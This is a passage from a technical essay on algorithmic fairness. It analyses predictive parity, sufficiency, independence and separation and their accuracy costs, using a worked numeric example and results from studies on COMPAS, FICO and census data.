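The derivation relies on the logistic loss, not the bottleneck. The logistic loss rewards information about the outcome without penalizing detail. The bottleneck adds a penalty for detail, which can make it worth discarding information that would have made the groups comparable.

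Keeping all three risk levels retains 1.57 bits about each person and 0.38 bits about the outcome. Merging the upper two reduces these to 0.97 and 0.33 bits. The merger therefore removes 0.6 bits of detail about each person and loses 0.055 bits about the outcome, which is worthwhile whenever β is below about 11. For β between about 3 and 11, the merged summary is the best of those that sort people into fixed levels, and it violates sufficiency.

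The full method, which may assign summaries at random, also fails sufficiency in this example at every finite β. The exponential formula gives every person some chance of receiving every summary in use, so each summary covers people at all three levels of risk. Because group A has more high-risk members, the outcome rate for each summary is higher in group A. Sufficiency holds only in the limit of infinite β, where compression no longer counts.

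*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) explains the general mechanism. A price computed from a customer's data usually contains less information than the data itself. If the protected attribute is related to the lost information, it partly makes up for the loss and so helps predict claims, even for someone who knows the price.

Developers can combine a bottleneck with whichever fairness criterion they choose, not only predictive parity. For example, Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018), in *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, compressed the features into an intermediate variable that was as informative as possible about the outcome while satisfying equalized odds.

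Tang and colleagues could reply that they mean only the half of the principle that favours information about the outcome. The second step then holds, but the loss function is what supports it. This reading also leaves calibration unexplained, because relabelling the scores changes neither mutual information nor sufficiency. The miscalibration term in the logistic loss rules out the wrong labels.

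### The prediction has to be detailed enough

Tang and colleagues define predictive parity in terms of the final prediction. For yes-or-no outcomes, they require equal outcome rates among people with the same yes-or-no prediction. A prediction with only two values usually can't capture everything the features reveal. In the example, selecting everyone with a score above 0.5 merges the 0.6 and 0.9 levels, as the coarser score did. The most accurate decisions therefore leave the same 0.006 bits of group information.

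In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) prove that a predictor equal to the true conditional probability satisfies predictive parity, but they note in an appendix that this result requires a continuous predictor. Tang and colleagues' argument likewise supports sufficiency of a detailed score, but not predictive parity of the decisions based on it.

Sufficiency can also apply to a model's internal features. Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, studied classifiers that may decline to make a prediction when unsure. Declining more often can raise overall accuracy while widening the differences between groups. To limit this, they added a penalty to the training loss based on how much the group reveals about the outcome once the network's internal features are known. They estimated it by fitting a separate predictor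 for each group to those features, then comparing the predictor for each person's own group with the predictor for a randomly chosen group. If the features satisfy sufficiency, the choice of predictor makes no difference.

### Sufficiency does not imply accuracy

The argument also doesn't show that a sufficient score is accurate. The score that gives everyone their group's base rate is sufficient, but its log loss in the example is 0.92 bits instead of 0.62. Recalibrating it after training would not help, because recalibration can remove only the miscalibration term and can't restore lost information, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado explain.

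Tang and colleagues are correct that there is no conflict between predictive parity and unconstrained optimisation, in the sense that the best score also satisfies predictive parity. But a developer who aims for predictive parity won't necessarily end up with an accurate model.

### How the three criteria trade against each other

Information theory can also express the other two criteria. The independence gap becomes I(f; *A*), what the score reveals about the group, and the separation gap becomes I(f; *A* | Y), what it reveals to someone who already knows the outcome. Hertweck and Räz, in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, broke down two of the gaps as follows:

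sufficiency gap = −I(Y; f) + I(Y; f | *A*) + I(Y; *A*)

separation gap = −I(Y; f) + I(Y; f | *A*) + I(f; *A*)

They call I(Y; f) accuracy and I(Y; f | *A*), the information that the score provides within groups, balance. I(Y; *A*) is the legacy term, because it depends on how outcomes already differ between groups and no model can change it. Subtracting one line from the other gives a simple rule:

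independence gap + sufficiency gap = separation gap + I(Y; *A*)

The rule holds for all four scores in this table. All quantities are in bits, and I(Y; *A*) is 0.075 in the example.

| Score | Log loss | Independence gap | Separation gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.620 | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 merged into 0.75 | 0.674 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.006 |
| Group's base rate | 0.924 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0 |
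| Overall base rate for everyone | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |

Merging two levels of risk considerably reduces the independence and separation gaps and creates only a small sufficiency gap. The third row also shows that a sufficient score can have far larger independence and separation gaps than the best score.

If a score satisfies independence, the rule implies that its sufficiency gap is at least I(Y; *A*). Since the sufficiency gap can't exceed the excess log loss, any such score in the example must have a log loss at least 0.075 bits above the minimum. So the final step of the survey's argument holds for independence when scores are judged by log loss, but this doesn't settle whether it holds for the accuracy of decisions.

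Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, went further by dividing the information about the group into four parts, none of them negative. Some of it is only in the prediction, some is only in the outcome, some is redundant because both contain it, and some is synergistic, meaning that it appears only when one looks at the prediction and the outcome together. The gaps are then sums of two parts each:

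- Independence gap: only in the prediction, plus redundant.
- Separation gap: only in the prediction, plus synergistic.
- Sufficiency gap: only in the outcome, plus synergistic.

A perfect prediction has only redundant information about the group, so it can violate independence but not separation or sufficiency. If an employer satisfies independence by approving the qualified half of one group and the unqualified half of the other, the result is pure synergy, and separation and sufficiency both fail completely.

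The legacy term I(Y; A) consists of the redundant part and the part found only in the outcome. When base rates differ, changing the model can shift information between these two parts but can't reduce their total, so independence and sufficiency can't both hold. If separation holds exactly, the independence and sufficiency gaps add up to I(Y; A), so reducing one raises the other by the same amount.

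Hamman and Dutta illustrated this by training neural networks on the Adult income data with various fairness penalties. The legacy term for gender was 0.037 bits throughout. A penalty for violating independence left an independence gap of 0.012 and a sufficiency gap of 0.025. Penalising all three violations at once brought the independence and separation gaps to zero and the sufficiency gap to the full 0.037, as would happen if the model gave everyone the same score. Even a penalty for violating predictive parity alone left a sufficiency gap of 0.019. Part of that gap may come from detail lost in reducing scores to yes-or-no predictions, if Hamman and Dutta assessed these networks the same way as their worked examples.

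Hertweck and Räz's experiments fit the by-product claim better. They trained logistic regressions on the Adult data, on 1,000 German credit records and on ProPublica's data, adding a penalty for one gap at a time. Penalising either the independence gap or the separation gap reduced both gaps but lowered accuracy. Penalising the sufficiency gap barely changed that gap and had no pronounced effect on accuracy. Hertweck and Räz think it plausible that ordinary training had already brought sufficiency close to its optimum, so the penalty could improve it only slightly.

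## Does predictive parity survive when scores become yes-or-no decisions?

In the example, people with a score of 0.6 are equally likely to have the outcome in both groups, but people selected from group A are more likely to have it than people selected from group B. With a threshold of 0.5, the outcome occurs for 630 of the 800 people selected from group A and 270 of the 400 selected from group B, so the positive predictive values are 0.79 and 0.68. The decisions violate predictive parity even though the score is perfectly calibrated and no rule is more accurate.

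The people above the threshold in group A lie further above it. Of those selected, 500 out of 800 have a risk of 0.9 in group A, against 100 out of 400 in group B. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, wrote this out as a formula. For a calibrated score, a group's positive predictive value is the average score of its selected members:

positive predictive value = Σ s · n(s) / Σ n(s)

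Here n(s) is the number of people in the group who have score s, and the sums run over the scores above the threshold. Calibration by group does not restrict how n(s) differs between the groups.

Predictive parity can fail even when both groups are selected at the same rate. In Garg and colleagues' example, two groups of 100 loan applicants have calibrated scores of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.75, and a threshold of 0.49 approves 60 people in each. Of these, 40 repay in one group and 35 in the other, because the first group has more people at 0.75.

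Benger and Ligett point out that if a score satisfies independence or separation, so does any decision based on that score alone, because the decision can't contain more information about the group than the score does. Sufficiency may not carry over, because it compares people who have the same score, and a threshold puts people with different scores together.

The threshold also determines whether predictive parity fails on positive predictive value or on false omission rate. At a threshold of 0.5, everyone rejected has a risk of 0.1, so the false omission rate is 0.10 in both groups. The lender with six-to-one costs selects only people at 0.9, so the positive predictive values are equal. But that lender rejects people at both 0.1 and 0.6, in proportions that differ between the groups, so the false omission rates are 0.40 and 0.27.

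*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) reports the same pattern for a logistic regression trained on ProPublica's data. With a threshold of 0.85, the positive predictive value was 0.92 for both white and non-white defendants, but the false omission rates were 0.38 and 0.46. With a threshold of 0.15, the false omission rates were both 0.11, but the positive predictive values were 0.42 and 0.50. The same model can therefore pass or fail either test depending on how its user weighs the two kinds of mistake. Baumann and colleagues took this as an argument against Northpointe's use of predictive values to judge a tool's fairness.

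### Infra-marginality

Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality. Marginal people have scores that barely qualify them, while infra-marginal people qualify comfortably. A decision-maker's treatment of marginal people reveals the standard they apply, but positive predictive value averages over everyone selected.

The problem first arose with outcome tests, which look for discrimination by comparing how often decisions about different groups succeed. By this test, if minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender must have demanded more of them. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain that repayment rates can also differ without discrimination, because the groups' risks have different distributions. If the outcome in the example is repayment, an outcome test would wrongly suggest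 that the lender demanded more of group A. Simoiu and colleagues developed an alternative that estimates thresholds and risk distributions together. When they applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that the ordinary outcome test could mislead in practice.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) extended the objection to every fairness criterion that compares groups by their counts of correct and incorrect decisions, including false positive rates. These statistics can differ between groups with different distributions of risk, even when the decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard. They prefer applying a single threshold to the most accurate available risk estimates. If a given mistake is equally harmful no matter whom it concerns, and the estimates are right, that rule also makes the best decision about each person.

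*Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) suggests a test that avoids the problem. The test compares outcome rates only among people whose score is exactly at the threshold, so any score that satisfies sufficiency passes. In the example, the people who only just qualify have a risk of 0.6 in both groups. But a regulator or developer who adopts this test no longer requires predictive parity of the decisions.

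### The price of equal positive predictive values

If a decision-maker insists on equal positive predictive values, the most accurate way to get them in the example is to reject 240 of the 300 people in group B with a risk of 0.6, chosen by lot. The rule then selects 160 people from that group, 60 with a risk of 0.6 and 100 with a risk of 0.9. The outcome occurs for 126 of the 160, or 79%, as in group A.

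Switching someone with risk p from the more accurate decision to the less accurate one reduces the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|. At a risk of 0.6, the reduction is 0.2, so the 240 rejections produce 48 extra mistakes among 2,000 people. Accuracy falls from 81% to 78.6%. The false omission rates, which were equal before, are now 0.10 and 0.24.

If the example is about loans, all the harm falls on group B. Of the 240 people who lose their loans, 144 would have repaid, and the group's true positive rate drops from 0.82 to 0.38. The lower-scoring group now faces a stricter standard under a criterion meant to prevent unfairness between groups.

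The best correction also depends on the sizes of the groups. If group A made up less than about 28% of the population, the best correction would be to leave the decisions for group B unchanged and lower group A's positive predictive value to 0.68. This would mean also selecting 157 of the 200 people in group A whose risk is 0.1.

### Rules that reject the most promising people

Baumann and colleagues worked out the general form of the best decision rule when positive predictive values must be equal across groups, assuming large groups in which every probability between 0 and 1 occurs. Their method finds the best selection in each group for a given positive predictive value, then searches for the best value.

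Fixing the target also fixes the average profit per selected person. If that profit is positive, the decision-maker wants to select as many people as possible while keeping the selected members' average probability on target. When the target is above the group's base rate, the decision-maker starts from the highest probabilities and works down until the average falls to the target, which gives an ordinary threshold. When the target is below the base rate, the largest selection starts from the lowest probabilities and works up until the average rises to the target. This gives an upper-bound threshold, which selects the least promising members of the group and rejects the most promising.

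Requiring equal positive predictive values can lead a lender to reject the applicants most likely to repay when a small group has a high base rate. In one simulation, a bank gained 7 from each repaid loan and lost 3 on each default, so without a constraint it would lend to anyone whose probability of repaying was above 0.3. One group had a base rate of 0.39, and another, a tenth of its size, had a base rate of 0.60. The unconstrained rule gave positive predictive values of 0.51 and 0.63. The most profitable way to equalise them was to bring both to 0.56. Because that is below the smaller group's base rate, the bank would lend to members of that group only if their probability of repaying was *at most* 0.84, while lending to members of the larger group above 0.37. In the smaller group, applicants who were nearly certain to repay would be turned away, and those who were nearly certain to default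 would get loans.

With equal-sized groups and the same distributions, both groups got ordinary thresholds, 0.44 for the group with the lower base rate and 0.08 for the other. The constraint again disadvantaged the group that was already less likely to get loans.

On ProPublica's data, the unconstrained rule detained everyone with a risk above 0.15 when the decision-maker treated releasing someone who reoffends as ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not. Equal positive predictive values required a threshold of 0.27 for white defendants and 0.05 for non-white defendants, so nearly all the non-white defendants would be detained. Baumann (2025) reprints this work in the dissertation *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* and questions whether such interventions are appropriate when they leave some subgroups much worse off.

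### When a threshold for each group is enough

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, found a condition that rules out these perverse cases. They too use "predictive parity" to mean only equal positive predictive values. Their condition compares the groups under the best unconstrained rule:

lowest positive predictive value in any group ≥ highest base rate in any group

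If this condition holds, every optimal rule with equal positive predictive values selects the people with the highest probabilities in each group. The running example narrowly satisfies the condition, since 0.675 is more than 0.65. The condition always holds if no group's base rate is above the decision threshold, for example when a school has far fewer places than applicants, or when a bad loan costs much more than a good one earns.

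Zeng and colleagues proved that when the condition fails, no optimal rule is a threshold by group if the less qualified group is a large enough majority and enough people fall between the decision threshold and a stricter one. Rejecting the best members of the small group then reduces accuracy less than holding the majority to the small group's standard. Failing the condition isn't enough by itself. Both of the bank simulations above violate it, because 0.51 is less than 0.60, but only the one with very unequal groups led to an upper-bound threshold.

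Zeng and colleagues built an algorithm on this result. It estimates each person's probability of the outcome, checks the condition, and searches for the most accurate set of thresholds that gives the groups equal positive predictive values. If the condition fails, they recommend choosing another fairness measure.

Accuracy fell only slightly. In simulated data with base rates of 0.2 and 0.6, the best possible accuracy was 78.1% without the constraint and 77.8% with it. On the Adult income data and ProPublica's data, accuracy hardly changed. Zeng and colleagues also trained networks to recognise attributes in photographs of celebrities. They measured disparity by adding up the distances between each gender's positive predictive value and the overall value. For the label "attractive", the algorithm cut the disparity from 0.169 to 0.075, and accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.5%. For "big lips",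 it cut the disparity from 0.115 to 0.023, but accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

Most of these losses are far below the 2.4 points in the example, which the formula |2p − 1| may explain. When many people have probabilities close to 1/2, a developer can move the threshold slightly and change only decisions that were nearly toss-ups. Both the number of changed decisions and the average loss from each grow with the size of the move, so the total loss grows roughly with the square of that size. In the example, no one has a risk between 0.5 and 0.6, and the expected loss from each changed decision is at least 0.2.

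### Equalising both rates

Full predictive parity requires equal false omission rates as well as equal positive predictive values. The false omission requirement is harder to satisfy, and it is also harder to audit because, as Garg and colleagues note, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Benger and Ligett published an exact method in 2026. The method considers all the pairs of positive predictive value p and false omission rate q that a decision rule could produce in a group. With a selection rate of μ, each pair has to satisfy

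base rate = μp + (1 − μ)q

For any given selection rate, selecting people with the highest scores first gives the highest possible outcome rate among those selected (p) and the lowest possible rate among those rejected (q). If this threshold rule can select only some of the people with a particular score, a lottery decides among them. Mixing the rule with a lottery over the whole group, at the same selection rate, lowers p and raises q until the two are equal. Each group therefore has a region of attainable pairs of p and q, with threshold rules along its outer edge.

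Decisions satisfy predictive parity if both groups have the same pair, so the pair must lie where the two regions overlap. Benger and Ligett proved that the most accurate choice is on the outer edge of the overlap. Their algorithm follows this edge piece by piece and finds the best point on each piece by solving a quadratic equation. At any point, the overall error rate is

error = overall base rate − μ(2p − 1)

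where μ is now the selection rate for the whole population.

In the example, the best pair is p = 0.81 and q = 0.25. The rule selects everyone at risk 0.9. Among people at risk 0.6, it selects five in seven in group A and one in seven in group B. The overall selection rate is 3/7, so the error is 0.49 − 0.43 × 0.62 = 0.224 and accuracy is 77.6%, a loss of 3.4 points.

| | Most accurate rule | Equal positive predictive values | Full predictive parity |
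|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value (A, B) | 0.79, 0.68 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| False omission rate (A, B) | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.24 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Selection rate (A, B) | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.16 | 0.71, 0.14 |
| True positive rate (A, B) | 0.97, 0.82 | 0.97, 0.38 | 0.89, 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 81.0% | 78.6% | 77.6% |

The selected pair in the example happens to lie on the edge of both groups' regions, so neither group needs a lottery that selects some lower-risk people over higher-risk ones. Usually the edge of the overlap belongs to only one group, and the decision-maker has to make decisions in the other group deliberately less informative. Baumann and colleagues had already pointed out that, except where the edges meet, full predictive parity means selecting some people ahead of others in their own group who have a higher probability of the outcome.

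The algorithm needs a finite set of scores calibrated by group, each person's group membership, permission to randomise, and overlapping regions. It doesn't need the original features or any retraining. Benger and Ligett tried it on aggregate American credit scores (FICO), COMPAS scores, and a logistic regression predicting income from Californian census data. The table gives rates for white and black people in the first two cases and for men and women in the third.

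| | FICO | COMPAS | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive values before | 0.91, 0.79 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.80, 0.76 |
| False omission rates before | 0.20, 0.13 | 0.33, 0.36 | 0.17, 0.14 |
| Positive predictive value after, both groups | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| False omission rate after, both groups | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy before | 88.2% | 66.3% | 81.9% |
| Accuracy after | 86.8% | 65.6% | 81.7% |

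Accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 1.4 points. In the FICO result, both groups would bear the loss. Black applicants would face a higher threshold, and their false omission rate, the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid, would rise from 13% to 23%. White applicants would face a partly random rule that raises their false omission rate to the same level without getting any Black applicant a loan.

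The COMPAS figures are illustrative because Benger and Ligett assigned each score the two groups' combined reoffending rate and treated the result as calibrated by group. In the census experiment, they estimated calibration from the training data, and the remaining gaps on new data averaged less than half a percentage point. They proved that each gap is at most twice the largest calibration error.

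Adding more groups shrinks the overlap and can eliminate it. If no overlap remains, a rule can satisfy sufficiency only by making the same decision about everyone in at least one group. In the extreme case, the rule selects everyone in group A and no one in group B, which formally satisfies sufficiency but is only 66% accurate in the example.

Another way to keep predictive parity is to allow more than two decisions. Benger and Ligett mention earlier work on classifiers that may abstain. Suppose the decision-maker in the example set aside all 600 people at risk 0.6 for further review. The positive predictive value would then be 0.90 and the false omission rate 0.10 in both groups, but someone would still have to decide about the people set aside.

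### Which criteria are free?

The best score satisfies sufficiency with no loss of accuracy, but requiring predictive parity when that score is turned into yes-or-no decisions usually reduces accuracy. The exceptions are cases where the groups have the same average risk on each side of the threshold. Tang and colleagues' conclusion that predictive parity involves no trade-off therefore doesn't hold for yes-or-no predictions in general. Criteria incompatible with predictive parity are also not the only ones that reduce the accuracy of decisions.

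A criterion can be incompatible with predictive parity without reducing accuracy. The argument that it must reduce accuracy assumed that the most accurate predictions satisfy predictive parity, and so violate any criterion incompatible with it. The loan example of Garg and colleagues is a counterexample. Its groups have base rates of 0.56 and 0.51, so equal selection rates and full predictive parity can't both hold. Yet approving the 60 people in each group with scores of 0.5 or more is as accurate as any rule can be. Requiring equal selection rates therefore doesn't reduce accuracy in this example, but requiring full predictive parity does.

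## Must equal selection rates or equal error rates cost accuracy?

Garg and colleagues' loan example showed that a fairness criterion can conflict with predictive parity without reducing accuracy. The theorems establishing such conflicts all follow from one identity, and none of them involves accuracy.

### The impossibility theorems

In a group with base rate p, a decision rule correctly selects a share p(1 − FNR) of the members. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the rule rejects. The rule wrongly selects a share (1 − p)FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) fixes the ratio between these shares, because there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong selections for every correct one. Chouldechova rearranged this as

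FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In group A of the running example, the most accurate rule gives 1.857 × 0.270 × 0.969 = 0.486, which is the 170 out of 350 found earlier.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. With the COMPAS base rates of 51% and 39%, the false positive rate would be 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. In the example it would be 3.8 times as high in group A as in group B. Some critics of ProPublica wanted the cutoff for "high risk" to be 7 instead of 4, but Chouldechova found large differences in error rates at that cutoff too. These differences matter if judges base sentences on the score. If high-risk defendants got eleven months and low-risk defendants got one, then with ProPublica's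 false positive rates of 45% and 23%, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 2.2 months more on average than white defendants who would not.

The identity leaves a gap, because a rule with no false positives can have equal positive predictive values and equal error rates whatever the base rates are. Full predictive parity closes it by also requiring equal false omission rates (FOR). The corresponding identity for rejected people is

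FNR = (1 − p)/p × FOR/(1 − FOR) × (1 − FPR)

When base rates differ, full predictive parity and separation can both hold only if predictions are always right or always wrong. For example, if full predictive parity holds and there are no false positives, the false negative rates can be equal only if they are zero. Predictions that are always wrong are as informative as perfect ones, because reversing them makes them correct.

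The same identity yields the theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Suppose a decision-maker has a score that is calibrated by group, and selects each person by lot with a probability equal to their score. The true positive rate is then y, the mean score among people with the outcome, and the false positive rate is x, the mean score among the rest. Calibration makes a group's mean score equal its base rate, so on average the lottery selects as many people as have the outcome. The positive predictive value and the true positive rate are therefore the same number, and the identity becomes

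x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

This equation describes a straight line. Groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only at x = 0 and y = 1, where prediction is perfect. In the example, group A is at x = 0.386, y = 0.792 and group B is at x = 0.201, y = 0.591.

When base rates are equal, the lines coincide, and a score can satisfy both calibration and balanced mean scores, for example by giving everyone the base rate. But equal base rates don't guarantee that a calibrated score will have balanced means, or that the most accurate rule will have equal error rates. Suppose everyone in one group has a risk of 0.6, while in another group 62.5% of people have a risk of 0.9 and the rest have a risk of 0.1. Both base rates are 0.6, but the most accurate rule has a true positive rate of 1.00 in the first group and 0.94 in the second.

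The conflict remains even when the criteria need to hold only approximately. *Inherent Trade-Offs* proves that a score can come close to satisfying them all only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Liu and colleagues quantify this with a lower bound on the separation gap.

Independence conflicts with calibration even more directly. A calibrated score has a mean equal to the base rate in each group, so even a perfect predictor can't have the same score distribution in groups with different base rates.

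### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Pleiss and colleagues asked how far a calibrated score can satisfy separation. Within each group, calibration sets a linear relation between the mean score of people with the outcome and the mean score of people without it. A developer can therefore equalise either mean across groups, or one weighted combination of the two kinds of error. Equalising two different combinations again requires perfect prediction or equal base rates.

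If neither group's score can be improved, the developer has to make the better-served group's score worse. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because the base rate is correct on average for a random sample. They proved that no calibrated score can meet the constraint with fewer errors, but expected most practitioners to object to withholding information at random.

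Sometimes even this is impossible, as in the running example. If everyone in group A were given the base rate of 0.65 as their score, the mean score of people with the outcome would still be higher than the 0.59 in group B. The means among people without the outcome can't be equalised either, because group B's can rise only to 0.33 and group A's is 0.39. Pleiss and colleagues found the same obstacle when they tried to equalise false positives on COMPAS scores. On the Adult income data they could equalise false negatives between men and women, but overall errors increased and the difference in false positives widened.

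### From incompatibility to cost

For scores judged by square or logistic loss, a short proof leads from incompatibility to cost:

1. The Bayes score has a lower expected loss than any other score.
2. The Bayes score is calibrated by group.
3. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score that is calibrated by group satisfies independence or separation.
4. The Bayes score therefore violates both, and any score that satisfies either one has a higher loss.

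The proof doesn't cover equal opportunity, because a calibrated score can sometimes satisfy it, as Pleiss and colleagues showed. The proof also depends on four conditions.

If the best model violates the constraint, meeting the constraint is certain to reduce accuracy only when no other model is equally good. Square and logistic loss guarantee a single best model for scores, but yes-or-no decisions can tie, since either decision is equally accurate for someone whose risk is exactly 1/2. Suppose the 600 people at risk 0.6 in the example were at 0.5 instead, with 300 in each group. A decision-maker could select everyone at 0.9, plus all 300 people at 0.5 in group B and 92 of the 300 in group A. The true positive rate would be 0.80 in both groups, and no rule would be more accurate.

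The proof that independence and separation reduce accuracy, while sufficiency does not, assumes that the developer's family of models contains the Bayes score. Otherwise, the result can reverse. If a developer has no features and can't use the group, the best score is 0.49 for everyone. This score satisfies independence and separation with no loss of accuracy, but the developer can't satisfy sufficiency.

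The developer must also have unlimited data, because the proof compares the best possible models, not models learned from a sample. Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.50 and 0.52, there are no features, and the developer has 50 records from each group. Estimating each group's rate separately gives an expected excess risk of about 0.0050 under the square loss. Independence requires one score for everyone, and estimating that score from the pooled records gives an expected excess risk of about 0.0026, of which only 0.0001 comes from ignoring the difference between the groups. The constrained model is better on average until each group has about 1,250 records.

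Finally, the training labels and population must match those used to judge accuracy. If lending records understate how often group B repays, the model that best fits the records isn't the one that best predicts repayment, and a constraint may make lending decisions more accurate.

When there are ties or the family of models is limited, a constraint can leave accuracy unchanged but cannot improve it, because the developer could have chosen the same model without the constraint. With limited data or mismatched labels, a constraint can make the model more accurate.

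### The cost to decisions in the example

Yes-or-no decisions need a different argument, because the most accurate decisions often lack predictive parity. Requiring a fairness criterion lowers the highest achievable accuracy exactly when every most accurate rule violates that criterion. The table shows the most accurate rules that satisfy each criterion in the running example, with the rates for groups A and B.

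| | Most accurate rule | Equal selection rates | Equal opportunity | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (A, B) | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.64, 0.40 | 0.51, 0.34 |
| True positive rate (A, B) | 0.97, 0.82 | 0.69, 0.85 | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| False positive rate (A, B) | 0.49, 0.19 | 0.14, 0.33 | 0.30, 0.19 | 0.16, 0.16 |
| Accuracy | 81.0% | 74.0% | 79.4% | 77.5% |

Requiring equal selection rates lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points. Selecting half of each group, as before, adds 60 expected mistakes among people in group A with risk 0.6 who are now rejected, and 80 among people in group B with risk 0.1 who are now selected. Any common rate between 40% and 50% gives the same accuracy, but the rate changes who is affected. At 40%, nothing changes for group B, while 400 people in group A lose their places.

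Equal opportunity lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points. The most accurate way to equalise the true positive rates is to reject about 164 of the 300 people at risk 0.6 in group A, which adds 33 mistakes. Raising group B's rate instead would mean selecting people at risk 0.1, only one in ten of whom has the outcome. If the example is about loans, about 98 people in group A who would have repaid are refused, and group B gets no additional loans.

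Separation lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. The rule selects everyone at 0.9. Among people at 0.6, it selects only 12 of 300 in group A but 237 of 300 in group B.

In the same example, requiring full predictive parity lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and requiring only equal positive predictive values lowered it by 2.4. Equal opportunity therefore lowered accuracy less than the criterion that Tang and colleagues expected not to lower it at all.

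### What determines the size of the cost

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved that the loss in performance from a fairness constraint depends on how many decisions it changes and how far the affected people's risks are from the decision threshold. For accuracy, the loss is the sum of |2p − 1| over everyone whose decision changes, as in the calculations above.

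They also showed that a constraint does not lower accuracy unless it requires more fairness than the most accurate rule already has. In the example, requiring that selection rates differ by no more than 0.40, or true positive rates by no more than 0.15, leaves accuracy unchanged. Beyond that level, each further reduction in the difference lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before it. Narrowing the difference in selection rates from 0.40 to 0.10 lowers accuracy by 3 points, because the decision-maker can reject people at 0.6. Closing the remaining 0.10 lowers it by another 4 points, because the only decisions left to change concern people at 0.9 or 0.1. When the difference is 0.10, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, which just meet the 80 percent rule, so that standard lowers accuracy less than half as much as strict equality does.

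Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give explicit thresholds for the best rules. If group A has the higher selection rate, the thresholds for independence are

group A: 1/2 + λ/(2π_A)  group B: 1/2 − λ/(2π_B)

Here π is each group's share of the population, and λ grows as the permitted difference shrinks. The smaller group's threshold moves further, because changing its selection rate by a given amount requires changing fewer decisions. In the example the groups are the same size, and selection rates can be equal once λ reaches 0.4, which puts the thresholds at 0.9 and 0.1. Changing a decision at either threshold adds 0.8 expected mistakes, so every common selection rate between 40% and 50% gives the same accuracy. For equal opportunity, the thresholds are 0.60 in group A and about 0.38 in group B.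 No one in group B has a risk between 0.38 and 0.5, so only group A's decisions change.

Sharma and colleagues estimate the whole fairness-accuracy frontier from each person's outcome probability and group, without using features. Developers can then tell how much of a measured accuracy loss comes from the fairness criterion and how much from the method they used to satisfy it.

These thresholds require the group attribute. If the developer can't use it, Menon and Williamson showed that the best rule for independence sets a separate threshold for each person, based on how strongly their features suggest membership of a group. Someone in group B whose features are typical of group A would then face a higher threshold.

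Fairness constraints reduce accuracy substantially when the features that predict the outcome also predict the group. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with people spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1. The outcome occurs for everyone above 0, and the group consists of everyone above some point t. When t is 0, outcome and group coincide, so any reduction in disparity reduces accuracy. As t increases, the two overlap less, and the decision-maker can impose a stricter fairness constraint without losing accuracy. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion. It defines the "price of fairness" as the increase in prediction error that a constraint causes. It proves that this increase is small if a person's probability of the outcome minus one half nearly always has the same sign as a quantity that depends on the sensitive attribute.

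### A lower bound for equal selection rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a bound that applies to any method of prediction. If selection rates are equal, then

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference in base rates

A group's error rate is at least the distance between its selection rate and its base rate. For example, a rule that selects 50% of a group in which 65% have the outcome must be wrong about at least 15% of the group. If two groups have the same selection rate, the distances between that rate and their base rates add up to at least the difference between the base rates, so the two groups' error rates must also add up to at least that difference.

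In the example, the bound is 0.65 − 0.33 = 0.32. The most accurate unconstrained rule has an error rate of 0.19 in each group, for a sum of 0.38. Because this sum is already above the bound, the bound can't be used to show that equal selection rates reduce accuracy. They do reduce it, by 7 points, and the error rates then add up to 0.52. The bound counts only the errors that different base rates make unavoidable, not those that come from uncertainty about individuals.

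The accuracy lost by equalising selection rates can be calculated exactly when prediction would otherwise be perfect. If a perfect predictor selects 650 people in group A and 330 in group B, equalising those numbers would require 320 wrong decisions, which would lower accuracy by 16 points. Better information can therefore increase this loss. Equal opportunity would not reduce a perfect predictor's accuracy.

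The bound adds the two error rates without regard to group size, so it also limits the overall error only weakly when one group is small. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error can be low even if the rule is wrong about a large share of a minority group. At least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, which is 0.16 in the example.

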